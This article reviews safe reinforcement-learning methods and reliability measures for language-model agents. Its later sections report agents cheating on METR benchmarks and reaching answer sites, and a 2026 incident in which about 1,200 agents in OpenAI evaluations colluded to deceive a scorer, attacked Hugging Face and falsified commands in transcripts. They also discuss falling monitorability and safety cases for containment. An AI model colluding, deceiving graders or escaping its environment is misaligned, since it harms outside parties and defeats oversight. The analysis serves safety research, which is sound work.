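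They could divide the allowance instead. A limit of about 0.17% for each option keeps the total at 1%. But crossing a busy loading bay may be impossible at that level, while an empty hall needs far less. They could give the loading bay 0.75% and the other five options 0.05% each, but this division suits only one route, and a new order of options may cross the bay twice. If the agent adjusts the allowance as it goes, its behaviour again depends on what has already happened.

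A more recent method, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, estimates the safety of an option from start to finish. Written rules give the probability that each single action is safe, and the safety of an option is the expected product of these probabilities. The agent learns this product from experience with a Bellman-like equation:

safety from here = safety of this action × (1 if the option stops, otherwise safety of the rest)

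It then multiplies the probability of choosing each option by the option's safety and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The researchers tested this on simulated city maps, where the agent had to avoid pedestrians during school hours and, on the larger map, a military zone. They defined four options by hand, each driving the agent to the next junction in one direction. On the larger map, agents that learned the safety estimates during training committed 87% fewer violations than agents with the same options and no protection, and 83% fewer than agents trained with a Lagrangian penalty. With estimates learned beforehand, agents committed almost no violations, although collecting the experience for those estimates may itself involve violations.

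These are large improvements, but the experiments assumed correct rules and perfect sensors. The rescaling also has little effect on moderate risks. If an agent is otherwise equally inclined to choose an option that is 98% safe and one that is 90% safe, it will choose the more dangerous one 48% of the time, unless it also learns from the reward to avoid that option. The product covers only the time until the option ends, so an option can count as perfectly safe even if it leaves the robot in a dead-end aisle with a forklift approaching.

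Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026) encountered a related problem in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, where a higher-level policy picks a nearby position as a subgoal and a lower-level policy moves the robot there. When the higher level only had to choose subgoals in safe places, it sometimes chose one behind an obstacle, which the lower level couldn't easily reach. They therefore added an estimate of the total cost up to the end of the episode and a penalty that rises when this estimate exceeds the limit, so that a single limit covers all subgoals together. The lower level also uses a learned model of the environment to predict a few steps ahead and learns to avoid movements that would end in an unsafe state.

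The method reportedly kept to its cost limit in long navigation and manipulation tasks that earlier methods failed to solve. But training starts with 30,000 random steps, so a company would want to train in a simulator.

A single safety option may have to meet conflicting requirements. *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher and colleagues, 2024) describes its agent as having two options, one for the task and one for recovering from danger. A simulated four-legged robot had to avoid obstacles without collapsing. Under the recovery option, it either ignored obstacles or collapsed in front of them, depending on how much weight was given to collapsing. The paper's method reduces the influence of the task reward during training wherever the predicted danger is high. The table compares this method with a simple penalty and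 with the unmodified recovery method, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Task reward | Collisions | Collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | 1,134 | 69.7 | 0.39 |
| Recovery option | 1,280 | 6.5 | 0.42 |
| Recovery and suppression, first setting | 1,215 | 4.4 | 0.43 |
| Recovery and suppression, second setting | 1,176 | 2.9 | 0.54 |

The first setting reduced collisions by a third and reward by 5%. The second reduced collisions further. The robot may also have collapsed more often under the second setting, but that difference is within the variation between runs.

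In a driving simulator, the method cut collisions by two thirds compared with the recovery method alone. Reward fell by a third, though the researchers call the loss small. The self-driving company Nuro, where several of them worked, deployed a variant on real vehicles. The researchers say it performed as it had in simulation but give no figures for the road.

### Risk estimates in a new environment

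Estimates of risk can become wrong more quickly than estimates of the average. Suppose Policy B moves to a building where collisions are twice as common, 4% instead of 2%:

| | First building | Second building |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 10 | 8 |
| Variance | 196 | 384 |
| 5% CVaR | −28 | −68 |

The average falls by 2 and the CVaR by 40. The change is also hard to notice quickly, because the first 100 episodes in the second building have a 23% chance of including no more than two collisions, the number the robot's owner would expect at the old rate.

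Risk-aware successor features don't protect against a change in dynamics, because it makes the covariances wrong as well as the stored totals. The safety estimates in option shielding also depend on how the environment behaves, but not on how the agent chooses between options, so engineers can retrain the higher-level policy without relearning the estimates.

OC3 is designed for uncertain environments, but the parameter distribution it is trained on can be wrong. Hiraoka and colleagues trained options on one distribution, then tested them with parameters drawn evenly from ranges of different widths. When the ranges were wide, OC3 did better than options trained on the average. This is encouraging, but the test varied the same physical parameters as the training. The researchers note that engineers should update the distribution with observations from the real environment, which OC3 doesn't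 do.

### Can people follow a plan made of options?

A plan such as "leave the storeroom, cross the hall, dock" is easy to follow if the options do what their names suggest. Engineers who write the options themselves, as in the city maps, can make sure of this. Learned options have no names, and the usual training objective doesn't require them to match human concepts.

Some of the requirements do seem compatible. A simulated running robot trained with OC3 learned one option for running and another for steadying its body, and used the second mainly under rare physical conditions. Hiraoka and colleagues argue that such options make a system easier to analyse and maintain. Jain and colleagues also say that safe options make an agent's behaviour more transparent, and illustrate this with the paths it takes through the grid. Neither group tested its claim with people. The researchers labelled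 the behaviour after observing it, which is also how the mistaken interpretations of saliency maps arose.

A name based on a few examples can be wrong in the situations that matter most. If engineers watch an option 50 times and it always steadies the robot, it could still do something else in up to 6% of its uses. A better test would show people the names of the options and ask them to predict what the robot will do next, including in rare situations. The names help only if these people predict better than a comparison group that sees only the robot's movements.

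### Has any system been tested on all four?

None of the systems in the table was tested on all four requirements at once.

| System | Rare bad outcomes | Changed task or environment | Options | Understanding by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Option-Critic | Indirectly, through variability | No | Learned | No |
| OC3 | Yes, with CVaR | Yes, altered physics | Learned | No |
| Risk-aware successor features | Yes, by counting failures | Yes, new rewards | No | No |
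| Option shielding | Yes, by counting violations | No | Written by hand | No |

OC3 comes closest to meeting the requirements together. It was tested on three of them, but only in simulation, and for changes in physics rather than new tasks. No row includes understanding, perhaps because testing it requires human participants, while testing the others requires only a simulator.

A project funded by the US National Science Foundation proposed to bring several of these aims together. It planned to develop explainable agents that plan with a hierarchy of subtasks, policies learned as logical rules, and risk-sensitive training that is easier to use. The award description gives the project's goals but no results. Showing that the parts work together would require testing them in one system, because a readable policy may become harder to follow once it has to keep track of its risk budget.

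## Do the same requirements apply to language-model agents?

Most of the agents in these experiments steered robots or played games. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language-model agents, which write software, search the web or serve customers by producing text and calling software tools. The four requirements apply to these agents too, but the evidence is different. An agent that writes down its reasoning seems easier to understand than a robot's neural network, and an agent with internet access can do real damage while developers are still testing it.

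### From movements to messages

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it to predict existing text. A common form of reinforcement learning then repeats three steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task, such as fixing a bug. The attempts differ because the model draws each token at random from the probabilities it has calculated.
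2. A grader scores each attempt. The grader can be a set of software tests, a known answer or another model.
3. An update makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. If all eight pass, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. An agent that fails 1% of the time passes all eight attempts in 92% of cases, so it rarely has a failure to learn from.

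| Term | Warehouse robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The network that chooses movements | The model, its settings and the software around it |
| State | Position, load, battery charge | The instructions and everything in the conversation so far |
| Action | One movement | One token, or one call to a tool |
| Episode | One shift | One attempt at a task |
| Return | Deliveries minus damage | The grader's score, often just pass or fail |

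The software around the model, called a scaffold, gives the model a list of its tools and carries out the tool calls the model makes. A company that changes the scaffold therefore has a new policy to test, even if the model is the same.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Chan and colleagues' measures describe how much an agent's scores vary. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a broader set for language-model agents, based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. It has four dimensions and twelve metrics:

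| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, when data formats change and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a score that combines the two |
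| Safety | How often the agent breaks no rules (compliance), and how serious the violations are when it does |

The researchers, at Princeton University, used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Another group had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26.

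Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats or made tools fail with 20% probability. They asked the agents to rate their confidence after each task and used another model, GPT-4o, to look for violations.

For T tasks, outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

where p̂ₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if all five fail, because the formula measures only whether the runs agree. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's results page, explains that an earlier formula gave zero to every task whose runs disagreed at all. Four readers pointed out the mistake.

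Five runs are also few enough to flatter an erratic agent. With K runs and a true success rate of p, a task's expected score is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

An agent that succeeds half the time at random should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average.

### What 24 months of progress changed

Rabanser and colleagues measured overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They found that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

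The table compares the least and most accurate of the 15 agents, with scores averaged over both benchmarks. Every score except accuracy runs from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 |
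| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 |

Calibration and compliance improved most, and the researchers found the same pattern over time. Discrimination, the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, hardly differs between these two agents. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The most accurate agent's confidence therefore matched its overall success rate fairly well, but gave almost no indication of which tasks it would fail. A company could not rely on that confidence to identify doubtful cases to send to a person.

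The rise in reliability is small partly because of how consistency is calculated. In Princeton's *Benchmark*, which lists results only for GAIA, an agent with 12.9% accuracy and one with 79.2% both have an outcome consistency of 0.84, because the first mostly fails every time and the second mostly succeeds every time. Few people would call them equally dependable, so the flat trend in this measure doesn't mean that newer agents are no better to work with.

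Other results are harder to dismiss. Agents tended to choose similar actions in each run but take them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when someone rephrased the request. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

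The researchers acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and that a model that judges violations can itself be unreliable. They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens, to zero wherever they could. Deployed agents may need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy, which would make them less consistent.

The researchers keep safety out of the overall average so that it can't hide rare disasters, but the safety score can hide them too because it is itself an average. It multiplies the chance of a violation by the average severity and subtracts the result from 1, with severities of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks and one with high-severity violations in 1% both score 0.99. The test is also small. An agent that committed no high-severity violation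 in the 26 airline tasks could still commit one in up to 11% of tasks of that kind.

### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy alone is enough only when it is perfect, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. If an agent always fails on the same known tasks, its owner can route those tasks to a person, which isn't possible when the failures change each time. Rabanser and colleagues add that perfect accuracy is likely to remain out of reach because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks.

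The objection has some force when the agent's job is fixed. If an airline's refund requests stay the same, harder benchmarks don't matter to it. Outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², where a is the average accuracy. At 80% accuracy this minimum is 0.36, so the agent could still behave very erratically. At 99% it is 0.96, so measuring consistency separately would add little.

Accuracy does not measure how severe failures are. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time, the remaining 1% could be misspelled names or deleted databases. Greater capability may even make the remaining failures worse if it leads the owner to give the agent more authority. The researchers recommend stricter requirements for more autonomous agents. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be a useful assistant to a programmer who reviews its work, but would be unacceptable if nobody reviewed it.

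The researchers also point out that some of the measures aren't always desirable. For example, a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but not very useful.

### One success or no failures

An agent with a 90% chance of passing a task has a 99.999% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts, but only a 59% chance of passing all five. Researchers call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of attempts.

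| Chance of passing one attempt | At least one pass in five | Five passes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 95% |
| 99.9% | almost 100% | 99.5% |

The first measure suits a mathematician who lets an agent attempt a proof many times and has software that can recognise a correct proof. Failed attempts use up only computing time. The second suits an airline, where every attempt affects a real customer and a later success doesn't undo an earlier wrong refund. A company that quotes pass@k for a customer-service agent describes what the agent can do at its best.

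Developers can train for either measure. If p is the chance of passing a task, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. Their slopes, k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ and kpᵏ⁻¹, show how much each gains from a small improvement on that task. For k = 5:

| Current chance of passing | Gain in average score | Gain in pass@5 | Gain in pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 3.28 | 0.0005 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.0005 | 3.28 |

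Training for pass@5 is risk-seeking. It concentrates on tasks the agent rarely solves and puts little weight on tasks it solves most of the time, where a customer-service agent still has the most to gain. Training for pass^5 is risk-averse and concentrates on making nearly solved tasks dependable. Like the CVaR gradient in the guarded maze, it provides very little learning signal to an agent that still fails at almost everything. A developer could start with the average score and gradually raise k in pass^k, as Greenberg and colleagues gradually lowered α.

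CVaR works poorly with pass-or-fail grades. The worst 5% of attempts are all failures until the agent passes more than 95% of the time, so below that level the 5% CVaR stays at zero even as the agent improves. CVaR becomes useful if the grader also records how bad each failure was, for example by giving a wrong refund a much lower score than a polite refusal.

Some risk-averse methods target neither measure. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* trains language models on people's preferences between answers while limiting the risk that the model departs too far from its original behaviour. A model could stay close to that behaviour and still fail the same task half the time.

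### How long a task can an agent complete?

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, relates an agent's success to the length of the task. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task, most of which involve software, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate as task length increases. The agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates. Both horizons are measured in human working time, so they don't show how long an agent can work alone, and agents are usually several times faster than people.

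GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon on the same tasks was 25 minutes, according to tdko, a contributor to an online forum. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 63 minutes on a larger set of tasks. METR (2026) then corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

An owner who needs 99% success can't tell from these figures how long a task the agent can handle. If GPT-5's success rate kept following the same curve, which falls with the logarithm of task length, its 99% horizon would be about 30 seconds, but this extrapolation is very uncertain. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

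The two GPT-5 figures also show that accumulated small errors don't fully explain failures on long tasks. If errors occurred at a constant rate, an agent that completed half of all 137-minute tasks would complete 88% of 25-minute tasks, but GPT-5 completed only 80%. Success also depends heavily on the individual task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

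This pattern limits what repeated attempts can achieve. If the mixed tasks each have a 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would pass about 66% of all these tasks at least once in five attempts, and about 34% all five times. If every task had a 50% chance of success, the figures would be 97% and 3%. Dividing a long task into stages would likewise help only if the agent can complete every stage at least some of the time.

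Recent figures are less certain still. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was measured at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours. One of the main researchers warned in a note for METR (2026) that people overstate the precision of these measurements. A week later, METR (2026) announced an expanded set of 228 tasks, but only 31 take people 8 hours or longer, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

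Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon hard to measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the model's horizon in June 2026 was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if evaluators excluded runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

### Pursuing the score outside the test

Agents in the Princeton study had also looked for shortcuts. Many went straight to websites that host the GAIA answers, until the researchers blocked the sites. A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and submit proof to an automated scorer. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, so an honest agent would have had to report failure on those.

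METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents instead found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of them worked together on ways to deceive the scorer. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an AI company outside OpenAI. The investigators concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

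The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had obtained the proof by the intended method, and they put great effort into getting around this check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented it. The agents acted on their own guesses about the scorer, so someone who knew exactly how it worked would not have predicted what they did.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks. It adds that the models had reduced safeguards and that one highly capable internal research model was the main driver of the incident. The incident therefore doesn't show how often a released product would behave like this.

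This behaviour resembles goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays skilful but pursues the wrong goal. On a solvable task, an agent that tries to solve the task and one that tries to obtain a passing score may do the same thing. They differ when the task is impossible, just as CoinRun agents differed only when the coin was somewhere unusual. To tell them apart, evaluators should deliberately include impossible tasks, in a secure environment, and check whether the agent admits failure. Training that rewards passing scores could have caused the agents' behaviour in this incident, but so could other parts of their training, and the incident alone isn't enough to tell which.

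The Princeton metrics weren't designed to detect this. Rabanser and colleagues exclude adversarial attacks and value alignment from their study, and they warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while its goals conflict with the user's. An agent that deceived the scorer in every run would have an outcome consistency of 1.

The case also violates the assumption of independent trials behind ordinary test statistics. The 1,200 agents shared ideas and gave one another assignments, so their failures had a common cause. Engineers could not count them as 1,200 independent trials, as they might with isolated agents. Testing one agent alone would also have missed what the group could do. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

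### Written reasoning as evidence

The investigators could discuss motives because these agents write out their reasoning before they act. They had about 1,300 transcripts with this reasoning, and found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. A robot's network leaves no comparable record, so an engineer who sees only the robot's movements might never learn whether it failed to recognise a limit or ignored it.

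An agent's written reasoning might still be a wrong explanation of its action. A customer-service agent may write that it is refusing a refund because the fare rules forbid it, when it would have refused this customer under any rules. Engineers can test the explanation by changing only the fare rules so that they allow the refund. If the agent still refuses, the rules didn't decide the case. Atrey and colleagues applied the same kind of test to saliency maps, and it is easier to carry out here because the situation consists of text.

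The record can also be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified some of the commands shown in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much text, but they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information before publication, though METR says it removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. The broad account of what the agents did is still well supported, but exact shares and motives are less certain.

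Monitorability, meaning how well an observer can tell from a model's reasoning what it is doing, may fall from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI reported such a fall in GPT-6 Astra. If the share of failures a monitor catches drops from 80% to 50%, evaluators need 60,000 episodes with no detected failure, instead of 37,500, to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 episodes. They would also have to know that the share had dropped.

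Developers could also damage the record of a model's reasoning by training on it. If they penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it may stop cheating or only stop mentioning it. The penalty decreases in both cases, so the training score can't show which happened.

### A safety case before training continues

OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that training of the most capable models should continue only with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries.

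Asking for one before further training moves the requirement to an earlier stage. A simulated warehouse robot can crash repeatedly during training without hurting anyone, so engineers usually don't have to show that it is safe until they are ready to install it. But a language-model agent may use real computers and networks during training and testing. The July incident happened before anyone had deployed the agents.

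A safety case for such a training run could rest on the agents' behaviour, on barriers around them, or on both. Behaviour alone is hard to rely on at this scale. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluation. Even if fewer than one agent in 10,000 tried to leave its isolated environment, a run with 50,000 agents could average nearly five attempts, and an agent that succeeded might help the others. The safety case therefore has to show that the barriers hold when agents try to get through them, including when many work together.

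Evidence about barriers can also go out of date. A more capable model might find a route that an earlier model missed in testing, so developers would need to update the case as training proceeds. They would also need to decide in advance which findings would stop the run. Otherwise, a developer under pressure to finish could revise the case after every bad result and carry on training.
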